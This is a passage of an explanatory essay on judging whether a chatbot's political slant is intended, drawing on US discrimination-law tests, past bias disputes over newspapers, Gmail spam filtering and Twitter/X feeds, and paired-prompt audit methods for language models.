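People who discriminate on purpose rarely write it down, so American courts have developed several ways to infer intent from other evidence. Suppose a company's chatbot shows the health care mismatch on dozens of other issues too, always giving the Democratic side the fuller answer. An investigator who suspects that the company intended this can use three of the courts' methods to organise the evidence.

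The most common method in employment cases comes from McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green (1973) and applies when the evidence of intent is circumstantial. The worker first establishes a prima facie case, a set of basic facts from which a court can infer discrimination if the employer does not explain them. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) lists four: the worker has a protected trait, suffered an adverse decision, was otherwise qualified, and was treated worse than someone without the trait. The worker has to prove these facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not.

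For the chatbot, the political side of a request takes the place of the protected trait. The investigator has to show that requests for the Republican case received worse answers, that the model could have answered them properly, and that matching requests for the Democratic case received better answers. A paired-prompt audit, which sends the model two requests that differ only in political side, can establish all three if it covers enough pairs.

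The standard for a prima facie case is the same for everyone, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost a promotion to a lesbian colleague, then was demoted and replaced by a gay man. The lower courts dismissed her suit because, as a member of a majority group, she had not produced extra evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The justices unanimously rejected that requirement, though courts may still consider such evidence, as the Congressional Research Service notes. An investigator should likewise require the same initial proof for a lean to the right as for a lean to the left, even if the politics of the developer's staff make one seem more likely.

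Once the worker has made a prima facie case, the employer must state a legitimate reason for its decision and offer some evidence for it, but it doesn't have to persuade the court that the reason is true. The chatbot's developer might reply that its raters preferred detailed answers, and that the model learned to write more detailed defences of Democratic policies because its training text contained more of them.

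The burden then returns to the worker, who must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that the stated reason is a pretext, a false explanation that hides the real one. Changing explanations are a typical sign. *Appeals court revives race bias claims over lopsided drug test response* (Romero, 2026) describes an employer that had given two different accounts of why it ordered a drug test. If the chatbot's developer first blamed its raters and later blamed a search tool the model did not use, the investigator could reasonably doubt both explanations. The rating records could also contradict the first explanation, for instance by showing that raters preferred equally detailed answers for both parties.

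The worker bears the burden of persuasion throughout, although lawyers often describe the method as burden shifting. The court need not find discrimination even if the employer's explanation is false. A company, for example, might invent a story about its raters because it was embarrassed that nobody had tested the model.

The method fits chatbots less well at the prima facie stage. A court can infer discrimination from an unexplained rejection because employers usually have reasons for rejecting people, so ruling out the ordinary reasons makes a forbidden one more likely. But a model can acquire a political lean without anyone having a reason to give it one, so the mismatch alone is much weaker evidence against a developer than an unexplained rejection is against an employer. It is a good reason to require an explanation from the developer but does little to justify presuming intent.

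The same difficulty affects the developer's reply. An employer that offers no reason loses if the court believes the worker's basic facts, but a developer may not know why its model writes longer answers for one party. Treating its silence as proof of intent would punish it for ignorance. European law is more flexible. Kelly-Lyth cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that an employer's failure to explain why it hired one candidate can be relevant to another candidate's discrimination claim, which lets a court decide how much weight to give the silence.

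Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, objected more broadly in a separate opinion in Ames, writing that the method has no basis in the text of Title VII, confuses courts and leaves out some valid claims. Under the statute a worker can win by showing that a forbidden reason was one motivating factor, but the pretext stage requires proof that the employer's stated reasons were not its true ones. If the chatbot's developer sincerely wanted detailed answers and also wanted to help the Democrats, the investigator could never show that the stated reason was false.

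The Supreme Court has so far left the three-stage method in place. It declined to reconsider it in late 2025 and again in January 2026, in Licinio v. New York, according to Employment Law Worldview's *rethinking summary judgment in employment discrimination litigation* (2026). Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* reports a further refusal. Courts do not need the three stages when there is direct evidence of intent, so an investigator who found an instruction to favour Democrats could skip them.

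### Arlington Heights: reading the record of a decision

Courts use a more open-ended method to decide whether a public body adopted a neutral policy for a discriminatory purpose. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1977 decision in *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Corp*. A nonprofit developer wanted to build subsidised, racially integrated housing in an almost entirely white suburb of Chicago. The village allowed only single-family homes on the site and refused to rezone it. The challengers had to prove that racial discrimination was a motivating factor in the refusal, but not that it was the only or main one.

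The Court listed several kinds of evidence, starting with the impact of the decision. Members of minorities made up 18% of the Chicago area's population but 40% of the income groups eligible for Lincoln Green, so the refusal arguably hurt them more. Impact alone is enough only in the rare cases where a pattern is so stark that nothing but race can explain it. In one such case, Alabama's legislature redrew Tuskegee's boundaries into a 28-sided figure that removed nearly all of the city's Black voters and no white ones. The chatbot's mismatches are not enough on their own, since raters' tastes and training text could also explain them.

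The next kind of evidence is history, because a series of earlier decisions with a discriminatory purpose makes another one more likely. An investigator would look at the chatbot's previous releases and at how the company responded to user complaints about them. If it had dismissed complaints from conservatives and acted on similar ones from liberals, that would count against it. A long record of correcting leans in both directions would help the company.

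The sequence of events may be more revealing. The Court said the case would have been far different if the village had always allowed apartments on the site and changed the rules when it learned of the project, but the village had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959. If the chatbot had treated both parties alike and the mismatch appeared a week after an executive complained that it was helping Republicans, the investigator would have good reason to ask what changed that week. A mismatch that grew gradually over several releases would be less suspicious.

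A departure from normal procedure can also suggest an improper purpose. The village had followed its usual steps and scheduled two extra hearings, partly to accommodate the nonprofit, but nobody had asked the village's planner for an opinion. The Court found this "curious" but gave it little weight because the challengers had not shown what part the planner usually played. An investigator who learns that the chatbot's developer skipped a test for political balance before release could face the same problem, since the omission is suspicious only if the company normally runs the test.

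A court may also grow suspicious if the factors a decision maker normally considers important strongly favoured the opposite decision. Arlington Heights had a policy of using apartments only as a buffer between single-family homes and commercial land, and although it had not applied the policy perfectly, it had used it to refuse other projects. If the chatbot's developer normally releases whichever version users rate highest, but this time chose a lower-rated one with a larger political mismatch, it would need to explain why.

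Finally, courts consider statements by the people who made the decision, in minutes, reports or occasionally testimony. The village board's minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning. Some residents who spoke against Lincoln Green may have been hostile to minorities, but the trial court did not attribute their motives to the board. An investigator should be similarly careful with an engineer's partisan posts on social media, which show the engineer's politics but little about why the company trained the model as it did. A message telling raters to prefer the Democratic answer would be far stronger evidence.

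The nonprofit lost its constitutional claim because the challengers did not meet their burden of proof. If they had, the village could still have tried to prove that it would have refused the rezoning anyway.

Of the three methods, this one suits a language model best, because the investigator doesn't have to presume that an unexplained mismatch was intentional and can weigh a suspicious sequence of events together with an ambiguous message. It also depends heavily on internal records. A party suing a private company can usually question its executives and demand their emails, whereas courts are reluctant to make public officials, such as the village board's members, testify about their motives, and privilege often protects those officials.

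### Mt. Healthy: removing the forbidden motive

Decision makers often have both a permissible and a forbidden reason for the same decision. On the same day as Arlington Heights, the Supreme Court decided the case of Fred Doyle, an Ohio teacher whose school board had declined to renew his contract. Doyle had quarrelled with cafeteria staff and sworn about students, but the board gave him two other specific reasons. He had made obscene gestures at two girls, and he had told a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress. The First Amendment protected his call to the station, so the lower courts ordered the board to take him back.

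The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977) set that result aside. An employee must first show that the protected conduct was a motivating factor, as Doyle had. The employer can then avoid liability by proving, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it would have made the same decision without that factor. This burden is heavier than the one in *McDonnell Douglas*, where the employer only has to produce a reason. The justices did not want a teacher to be better off for having called a radio station if the board would have ended his contract anyway.

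Suppose the investigator finds an email in which an executive tells the team to write fuller defences of Democratic policies, and the team adds a line to the rater guidelines. That is enough to show a political motive. The developer must then prove that the outcome would have been the same without that motive. It might show that the team had already planned to reward detailed answers, that the line only repeated what raters were already doing, and that the mismatch was just as large before anyone added the line.

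Nobody can rerun the school board's meeting without the radio call, but a developer can sometimes rerun a model without the instruction in question. If the instruction was in the system prompt, an engineer can delete it and send the same requests again within the hour. If it was in a rater guideline, the company might have to collect new ratings and retrain the model, which costs far more, and the new model would differ slightly from the old one by chance.

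Such an experiment tests whether the instruction changed the answers, whereas the justices in Doyle's case wanted to know whether the board would have made the same decision anyway. If the mismatch is equally large without the executive's line, the executive intended a slant but failed to add any, and the slant that users see is emergent. If the mismatch disappears, the instruction caused it, but the company might still argue that it would have adopted the same wording for another reason. The experiment also has to remove every political instruction, because if two lines have the same effect, deleting only one at a time could make each look harmless.

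The effect of proving that the decision would have been the same without the forbidden motive depends on the law. In constitutional cases like Doyle's, this proof defeats the claim. Under Title VII, as amended in 1991, a worker establishes a violation by proving that a forbidden motive played a part. An employer that then proves it would have made the same decision anyway mainly avoids paying damages and having to hire or reinstate the worker. The two rules differ on whether a forbidden motive is wrong only if it changed the result or whenever it played a part. An investigator of political slant should report separately whether a company tried to tilt its model and whether the attempt changed the model's behavior, since a company whose attempt failed still told its staff to tilt the model.

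### Whose intent counts in a company

All three methods require someone whose purpose the court can examine. The Massachusetts legislature and the Mt. Healthy school board acted by vote, so the courts at least knew who had made the decision. A chatbot's behaviour comes from the choices of executives, researchers and raters, who may want different things and may never meet.

Executives are the simplest case because they have authority to set the company's goals. If the chief executive orders a slant and staff carry out the order, the company intended it, even if the engineers thought they were improving clarity. But the order must have affected the model. A chief executive who privately hoped for a left-leaning chatbot but told nobody did not cause its slant.

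Courts also ask what the people who made the decision knew. Law360's *11th Circ. Backs Navy Win In Worker's Retaliation Case* reports on a former Navy employee who said she had lost her job for reporting a breach of a settlement. The appeals court declined to revive her suit, noting that the key decision makers had not known of her complaints. Similarly, if a testing team discovers the chatbot's mismatch but never tells the managers who approve the release, those managers can't have released the model because of a slant they didn't know about.

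Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011) limits a company's ability to use that rule to escape liability by pointing to an ignorant manager. The supervisors of Vincent Staub, a hospital technician and army reservist, resented his military duties and made accusations against him. A human resources executive who did not share their hostility then dismissed him. The Supreme Court held that the hospital could be liable if the supervisors had acted from that hostility, meant to get him fired, and caused the dismissal.

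A researcher who deliberately puts partisan examples into a fine-tuning set resembles Staub's supervisors. The researcher uses authority that the company granted, intends the result, and gets it through a manager who approves the data without reading it. A court might well attribute that intent to the company, and that would be a fair legal conclusion. But saying "the company intended it" would be misleading as a description of where the slant came from, because one employee chose it and the leadership did not.

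Raters have much less authority. Many are contractors, and each judges a small share of the answers. A rater who marks down conservative answers out of dislike intends to penalise those answers, but doesn't decide how the developer will use the scores. Raters are like the residents who spoke against Lincoln Green in that respect, but a village board can ignore a speech, whereas training uses ratings to change the model's behaviour directly. A large group of raters with the same dislike could therefore shape the model without persuading anyone. The resulting slant is still emergent from the developer's point of view if the developer recruited and instructed the raters without regard to politics. It becomes intended if the developer chose raters for their politics, or discovered the pattern and kept it because it liked the result.

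It may also be that no one person knew enough to predict the slant. One team knows that the raters lean left, another knows that the reward model exaggerates their preferences, and a third decides to train on its scores for longer. Together they know enough to predict it. Courts sometimes combine what several employees knew to establish what a company knew, but they are much more reluctant to find that a company intended something no individual employee intended. Feeney's definition gives them good reason, since even a single person who knew all three facts would only have foreseen the slant.

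## What happened when newspapers, spam filters and social feeds were accused of political bias?

Critics accused newspapers, email services and social networks of political bias before they accused chatbots. Investigators of these older cases often had better evidence than two mismatched chatbot answers on health care. One team compared hundreds of newspapers under different owners, and another ran a randomised experiment inside Twitter. They measured slant well but found it much harder to establish why it was there.

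### Newspaper owners and their readers

A newspaper may lean politically because its owner has political aims or because its readers prefer that slant. In *What Drives Media Slant?*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010) tried to separate these explanations for American dailies. To measure slant, they found short phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other in 2005. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then counted such phrases in the news coverage of 433 papers, leaving out opinion pieces where they could, and scored each paper by which party's speech it resembled.

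A count of partisan phrases can reflect a newspaper's subject matter rather than its politics. The Chicago Defender, a historically Black newspaper, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average, and the economists left it out. Many of its matches came from the phrase "African American", which in Congress is a strong sign of a liberal speaker. An auditor who counts partisan words in a chatbot's answers could also mistake their topic for political slant.

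Newspapers in Republican areas used more Republican phrases. Readers' politics explained about 20% of the variation in slant, and the pattern held among papers with the same owner. To check whether the papers had instead shaped their readers' politics, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each area's politics from its church attendance, which local news coverage is unlikely to change, and the relationship with slant remained. The owner's identity explained only about 4% of the variation, too little to distinguish from chance, and the political donations of newspaper companies and their executives did not predict slant.

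This result doesn't show that most newspaper slant was unintended. An editor who prints "death tax" to please conservative subscribers has still chosen a slant, for a commercial reason. The phrase counts can't show how many editors did this and how many simply wrote like the people around them. The result is also an average, so a particular owner could still have dictated coverage. And the index compares newspapers only with one another, so it would not have detected a leftward lean that every paper shared equally.

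Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to give answers that please its users, can also produce a political slant even when the owner has no political aim. Researchers would struggle to repeat the comparison of owners for chatbots, though, because a handful of companies make most of the popular ones. With so few owners, a match between a chief executive's politics and a chatbot's answers could easily be a coincidence.

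### Campaign email in the spam folder

During the 2020 election, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, opened 102 email accounts, split equally among Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for messages from presidential and congressional candidates. They collected 318,108 emails in five months. In accounts that the team left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican email and 8.2% of Democratic email to spam. Outlook and Yahoo leaned the opposite way. Outlook sent 95.8% of Democratic email and 75.4% of Republican email to spam, and Yahoo's rate for Democratic email was 14.2 percentage points higher than its rate for Republican email. If Gmail's gap were proof of Google's politics, Outlook's gap would also be proof that Microsoft, which runs Outlook, was helping the Republicans.

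The two parties may simply have written different kinds of email. The researchers could not make candidates from both parties send identical messages, so they used a statistical method called propensity score matching. For each email, they estimated the probability that it came from a particular party, given features such as its length, links and capital letters. They then paired each email from the party that a service filtered more with one from the other party that had a similar probability, and discarded emails without a close match. They repeated the matching with words typical of particular campaign topics. Gmail's gap narrowed for some topics but stayed above 40 percentage points.

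Matching removes only the differences researchers match on. Iqbal and colleagues could not see how many other users had reported a campaign's emails as spam, and they chose not to match on which companies delivered the mail. Four companies sent over 80% of the Republican email and four sent over 80% of the Democratic email, but only two served both sides. The team thought it highly unlikely that a filter would penalise mail just for coming from a large marketing firm. That may be right, but a campaign's own sending habits can also damage its reputation with a filter.

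The researchers also tested whether the filters responded to users' actions. Reading the emails made almost no difference, but moving them between folders changed Gmail's filtering a great deal. However, the researchers tested each kind of move on only four Gmail accounts.

| What the team did in Gmail | Republican email sent to spam | Democratic email sent to spam |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.6% | 8.2% |
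| Repeatedly moved everything in the inbox to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Repeatedly moved everything in spam to the inbox | 5.3% | 0% |

A filter this responsive could have learned its slant from its users. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that some voters had marked certain campaign emails as spam and the filters had then applied those choices to other people's email. If so, Gmail acquired its slant much as a reward model acquires one from its raters. The researchers wrote that they had "no reason to believe" that the companies had deliberately created the biases to influence voters. But this remark is weak evidence of innocence, because their experiment could not have detected an engineer's instruction to do so.

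Chatbot auditors write the requests themselves, so they can send a model the matched messages that Iqbal's team could not get from the candidates.

### What officials and judges said about Google's intent

The Republican National Committee (RNC) and the party's two congressional campaign committees cited the study in a complaint to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in April 2022. They argued that Gmail's filter amounted to an illegal corporate contribution to Joe Biden and other Democrats. Under federal law, something of value counts as a contribution only if the giver's purpose is to influence a federal election, so the complaint depended on Google's motive.

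In *MUR 7991* (2023), the FEC was willing to presume that Google's spam filter had a disparate impact on the parties. It still found "no reason to believe" that Google had made a contribution, because Google had credibly shown that it ran the filter for commercial reasons. The study made no findings about why the gap existed and, in the commission's view, established only a correlation. The vote was 6-0, according to the FEC's *MUR #7991* docket.

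With that vote, the FEC decided not to investigate. Google had objected that the study used only 34 Gmail accounts and ignored other users' spam reports and whether senders had authenticated their mail. But the FEC acknowledged that Google had not explained "with any specificity" why the filter treated the parties differently. The need to filter spam does not explain that difference, just as an employer in a McDonnell Douglas case could not defend itself by saying only that it needs a hiring process. The FEC required less of Google because the complainants had not produced enough evidence to justify an investigation.

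The RNC also sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had diverted its emails to spam for a short period each month from February to September. TechRadar's *Gmail does not discriminate against Republicans, judge rules* reports the first dismissal, in 2023, but its headline overstates the ruling. Judge Daniel Calabretta called the suit a "close case" and ruled that the RNC had not sufficiently alleged bad faith, but he made no finding that Gmail was neutral.

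The RNC returned with a more detailed complaint. *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, recounts its allegation that the diversions stopped once it sued, even though it sent more email before the November election. Courts look for suspicious sequences like this under Arlington Heights, but the same thing would happen if the lawsuit had prompted Google's engineers to find and fix an unintentional fault.

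Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services that filter material in good faith. According to Goldman, Calabretta ruled in 2024 that the law did not bar the suit, since the RNC had alleged bad faith. He still dismissed the case, this time permanently. TechRadar's *Republican National Committee loses legal claim* reports that he concluded California's unfair competition law did not cover the conduct the RNC alleged.

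In *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 January without deciding whether Google had acted deliberately. It held that the RNC could not sue under California's civil rights act because it was not a Gmail user and had not tried to become one. The RNC could not get an injunction because, by its own account, the diversions had ended. Its other claims failed for similar legal reasons. At this stage judges ask whether a complaint would succeed if its allegations were true, so no court weighed evidence about Google's intent.

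FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson raised the subject again in August 2025 in a letter to Google's parent company. The letter, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* (2025), comes closest to an official accusation of intent. Ferguson wrote that recent reporting "suggests" that the company's administration of Gmail "is designed to have partisan effects", and that it "may" be breaking consumer protection law. He did not find a violation, and Axios' *Scoop* (2025) noted that the agency was not announcing an investigation. As evidence of motive, he cited a leaked video of executives upset by Donald Trump's victory in 2016. Like an engineer's partisan posts, the video shows how some people at the company felt about an election, but not why a filter blocked an email.

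There was also a plausible innocent explanation for why Gmail flagged emails from WinRed, the Republicans' main fundraising platform, more often than those from its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. Krebs on Security (2025) asked companies that run spamtraps, which are email addresses set up to catch unsolicited mail. Two such companies found WinRed's emails in their traps far more often than ActBlue's. A sender who reaches many spamtraps has probably bought or scraped its list of addresses. The chief executive of one of the companies, SURBL, which supplies a blocklist of suspect web domains, said the content of the emails made no difference.

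Google then announced that it had stopped using SURBL's list, which Republicans thought had flagged them improperly. emailexpert's *The Reputation Service That Got Caught in Political Crossfire* describes the decision as sacrificing a neutral service for political convenience. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reports an estimate by two academics, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, that spam filtering cost Republican fundraisers $117 million in 2025. In the eleven weeks before Google dropped the list, first-time donations through WinRed were 75% below normal across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo. The loss may have been large, but a fall at three competing services suggests a shared cause, such as WinRed's sending habits, more than a plan at Google. If so, the spamtrap rule resembles Duke Power's diploma requirement, though it is easier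 to defend because hitting spamtraps is closely related to sending spam.

Google has since changed how Gmail treats campaign emails, but nobody has settled whether any bias was intended. *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that from 8 September 2026 verified campaigns of any party could reach personal inboxes directly, as long as users marked no more than 0.3% of their emails as spam over 14 days. Chatbot developers may well respond to accusations of bias by changing their products too, but neither such a change nor a dismissed lawsuit would show where the original lean came from.

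### Twitter's experiment on its own feed

Outsiders had to infer how Gmail's filter worked, but Twitter could compare users with and without its own system. In 2016 the company began using machine learning to choose and order the posts in each user's home timeline. It kept a randomly chosen control group, including nearly two million daily active accounts, on the old reverse-chronological feed. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues used this experiment in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) to measure how far personalisation increased the reach of political posts.

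In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. It also favoured right-leaning news sources in the United States. Users were assigned to feeds at random, so differences between the two groups of users cannot explain the result. This is much stronger evidence of cause than the Gmail study, at least about the algorithm as a whole.

The experiment did not show why the algorithm had this effect, because switching the whole system off removes all the possible causes at once. Right-wing politicians may have written posts that drew more replies, or their supporters may have been more active, and an algorithm that rewards such activity would then have promoted those posts. An engineer could also have given some kinds of post extra weight, with or without a political aim.

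A deliberate plan seems unlikely, since it would have had to favour the right in six countries with different parties. It would also have contradicted the belief of Twitter's critics that the company favoured the left. The FEC had already rejected complaints that Twitter's moderation during the 2020 election was an illegal gift to Biden. People predicting the feed's lean from the presumed politics of Twitter's staff would probably have got the direction wrong.

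Once the company had the result, keeping the algorithm would have meant leaving a known slant in place. Similarly, when developers remove a language model's system prompt, or compare the model before and after a stage of training, they may learn which component causes a slant but not why anyone built the component that way.

### The jump in engagement on X in July 2024

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022 and later renamed it X, suspicion shifted from the company's staff to its owner. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the posts that the algorithm chose for users with those they would have seen in chronological order. Musk's account gained far more from the algorithm than any other. During the study period, the technology newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had deployed code to boost his posts, which Musk denied.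 The allegation made the measurement more telling because such code could have produced the result.

The evidence from the following year's election campaign is mostly about timing. On 13 July 2024 a gunman tried to assassinate Trump at a rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, and shortly afterwards Musk endorsed him on X. Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian media scholars, looked for a structural break, a point where a data series shifts in a way its earlier course would not predict. They first compared engagement with Musk's posts to engagement with other prominent accounts' posts, then compared Republican-leaning with Democratic-leaning accounts.

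They found a break in engagement around the day of the endorsement. According to figures that the writer ChrisO_wiki quotes from their paper, views of Musk's posts afterwards rose by 138% and retweets by 238%, far more than for the other accounts they monitored. Tech Policy Press' *New research points to possible algorithmic bias on X* reports that some Republican-leaning accounts also appeared to benefit and calls the findings preliminary.

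X could have produced such a jump by changing its code. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) reported in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* that about half the posts in users' timelines came from accounts they did not follow. A small change to how X recommended posts could therefore have given an account a much larger audience within hours.

But the effect of a code change on 13 July would be hard to isolate. The attempted assassination that day would have drawn people to political posts on any platform, and the endorsement of a candidate by X's owner was also news. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* quotes an abstract that describes a shift in engagement for all the accounts the two scholars examined. They read the shift as a sign of changes to the platform, but a surge of public interest could also have caused it.

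Comparing Musk with other prominent users should remove the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, but not the effect of his endorsement, because the others did not make one that day. An unchanged algorithm might also have magnified a real rise in interest by showing his posts to more people as more users responded to them. Graham and Andrejevic were right to say only that the pattern "suggests the possibility of algorithmic prioritisation".

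Even proof that the code changed on that date would not have shown why it was changed. Engineers might have been preparing for heavy traffic or testing a new way to rank breaking news. An instruction from Musk to promote his own posts would be much better evidence of intent, though his motive might be vanity more than a wish to help Trump.

The timing of a shift can be more informative for a chatbot than for a social feed, because an auditor can keep the questions fixed. Graham and Andrejevic could not show the same posts to the same people under the old algorithm. If a developer keeps its previous model available, an auditor can send both versions the same requests on the same day, so a surge of public interest cannot explain a difference between them. The new version may still contain many changes unrelated to politics, and any of them could have caused the shift.

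## How do audits test whether a model treats the two sides differently?

Economists have long tested employers with matched job applications, and auditors of language models have borrowed the method. In 2001 and 2002 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented CVs. They randomly gave half the CVs names common among white Americans, such as Emily and Greg, and the other half names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004) reports that employers called back 9.7% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, differences in schooling or experience could not explain the gap.

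Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters used the same design, known as a correspondence study, on a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). They sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies, with up to 1,000 for each. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of hearing back by 2.1 percentage points, from about 25% for white names. Some companies showed almost no gap, while the fifth with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. A chatbot audit that reports only one average across all political topics can hide the same kind of concentration.

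### From two CVs to two prompts

A paired-prompt audit replaces the two CVs of a correspondence study with two requests, and the employer's call with the model's answer. The design closest to a correspondence study keeps the question identical and changes only the information about the user, such as which party the user volunteers for. If the question is how to register to vote, both users should get the same answer.

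Audits of how a model treats viewpoints must use more loosely matched prompts, such as one asking for the case for stricter gun laws and another asking for the case against them. Even an impartial writer would use different evidence in the two essays, so some differences between them don't indicate slant.

Everything else should stay the same, so the auditor sends both requests to the same version of the model, with the same system prompt and memory switched off. Each request gets a new conversation. In a shared conversation, the first request would be part of the model's input when it answers the second, and the model could adjust its second answer to match the first.

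Order matters when one prompt contains both sides, as when an auditor asks a model to pick between two candidates. David Rozado found in 2025 that models choosing between two CVs tended to favour the one that came first in the prompt. If a model picks the Democrat 80% of the time when the Democrat comes first and 50% when the Republican does, an auditor who always lists the Democrat first will report 80%. Using both orders equally often gives 65%, which removes the 15 points added by position.

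A model's answers also vary from one try to the next. If it refuses one request in ten at random, regardless of politics, an auditor who tries each half of a pair once will see exactly one refusal in 18% of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Repeating each request shows how much the answers vary when the politics stay the same, and the auditor can compare the gap between the sides with that variation. Testing several wordings of each request also helps, because a gap that disappears when "defend" replaces "argue for" is poor evidence of slant.

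The people or programs that score the answers should not know which model wrote them or what result the auditor expects. Hiding the political side is harder, because an essay in favour of gun control usually makes its side clear in the first line. Narrow questions help a little, because even someone who dislikes an essay's conclusion can count its pieces of evidence fairly reliably.

An audit needs to measure refusals, hedging and quality separately. If a model refuses half of the conservative requests and writes excellent essays for the rest, comparing only the finished essays will miss the difference in treatment. Another model might answer every request but attach warnings only to one side's arguments. In a combined score, a lean to the left in refusals could cancel out a lean to the right in quality.

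### Questionnaires and unstable answers

Many audits skip the pairing and give the model a political questionnaire written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave seven chatbots quizzes that place people on a partisan scale, and found that all except Grok had changed little in response to the new politics in Washington. Respondents to the most popular questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, say whether they agree with a series of statements. The test converts their answers into an economic score, from left to right, and a social score, from libertarian to authoritarian.

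Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025) gave this test to eight models, and all eight came out economically left and socially libertarian. Their paper, *The Hidden Bias*, acknowledges criticisms that Paul Röttger and others made of such tests in 2024: the results are unstable, small changes in the prompt can alter them, and the multiple-choice format is artificial. Röttger's team had found that models often gave different answers when free to reply in their own words.

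Löhr and colleagues found a similar instability when they translated the questionnaire. In Czech, GPT-4.1-mini's economic score moved 0.49 points to the right on a scale from −1 to 1. This may not be an error, since the model may really behave differently in Czech. Either way, one form of the questionnaire in one language cannot establish a model's politics.

A questionnaire also measures which positions a model agrees with, not whether it treats the two sides differently. A model could agree that the rich should pay more tax and still write equally good speeches for and against the idea, as a professional speechwriter might.

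### Ratings by ten thousand Americans

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had models write open-ended answers to political questions and asked members of the public to judge them. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 topics. Raters compared two answers at a time without knowing which models had written them.

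Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. One answer, from an Alibaba model, argued for abolishing the death penalty because it gives people no second chance, but didn't mention victims' families or whether executions deter crime. Raters perceived the strongest lean in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. Models from Elon Musk's xAI came second. Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

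Republicans perceived a larger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw one in the models of seven of the eight companies, so the finding is hard to dismiss as a complaint by one party's supporters. A short instruction to be neutral made answers seem less slanted, particularly to Republicans.

The method has the opposite weakness to a questionnaire because its results depend on readers' opinions. Hall told Harrison that users may regard a factually wrong answer as neutral and a correct one as partisan. The study limited this problem by covering topics that depend mostly on values. The problem would be bigger for a question about vaccine safety.

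This study compared two models' answers to the same question, so it was not a paired-prompt audit like the CV experiments. Its ratings measured which side the answers seemed to take, not whether a conservative who asked for help would have received worse help.

### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested six chatbots with questions based on theirs and sorted each answer by whether it contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek's V4 Pro in 70%. Gab's Arya did so in 50%, although it is marketed as conservative. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

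The newspaper had told the models to answer in no more than 30 words and at a ninth-grade level (about age 14). *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication that removed these conditions one at a time. The replication then also dropped "fringe" questions, keeping only those where at least 30% of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. For example, it dropped a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, since most Republicans would also say no.

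| Conditions | GPT-5.5: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's own result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the same instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

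None of the instructions mentioned politics. The 30-word limit clearly had an effect, since it left little room for a second opinion. The word "essay", which appeared in an instruction not to add a title, may have prompted the models to argue for one side, although the differences between versions of that instruction were within the margin of error.

This is a serious problem for using the 80% figure to describe what ChatGPT's users see. But balance was possible within the limit, since nearly all of Gemini's answers were balanced under the same conditions. A very short answer may also show which argument a model puts first when it can't include them all. The test is better evidence of a difference between the chatbots than of how one-sided each is in ordinary use.

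The replication also found a lean that the newspaper's categories would miss, because a model can mention both sides and still recommend the left-leaning policy every time. Other models scored the answers from the most realistic version of the test for any such preference. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's answers therefore covered both sides but still leaned left.

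### The developers' own evaluations

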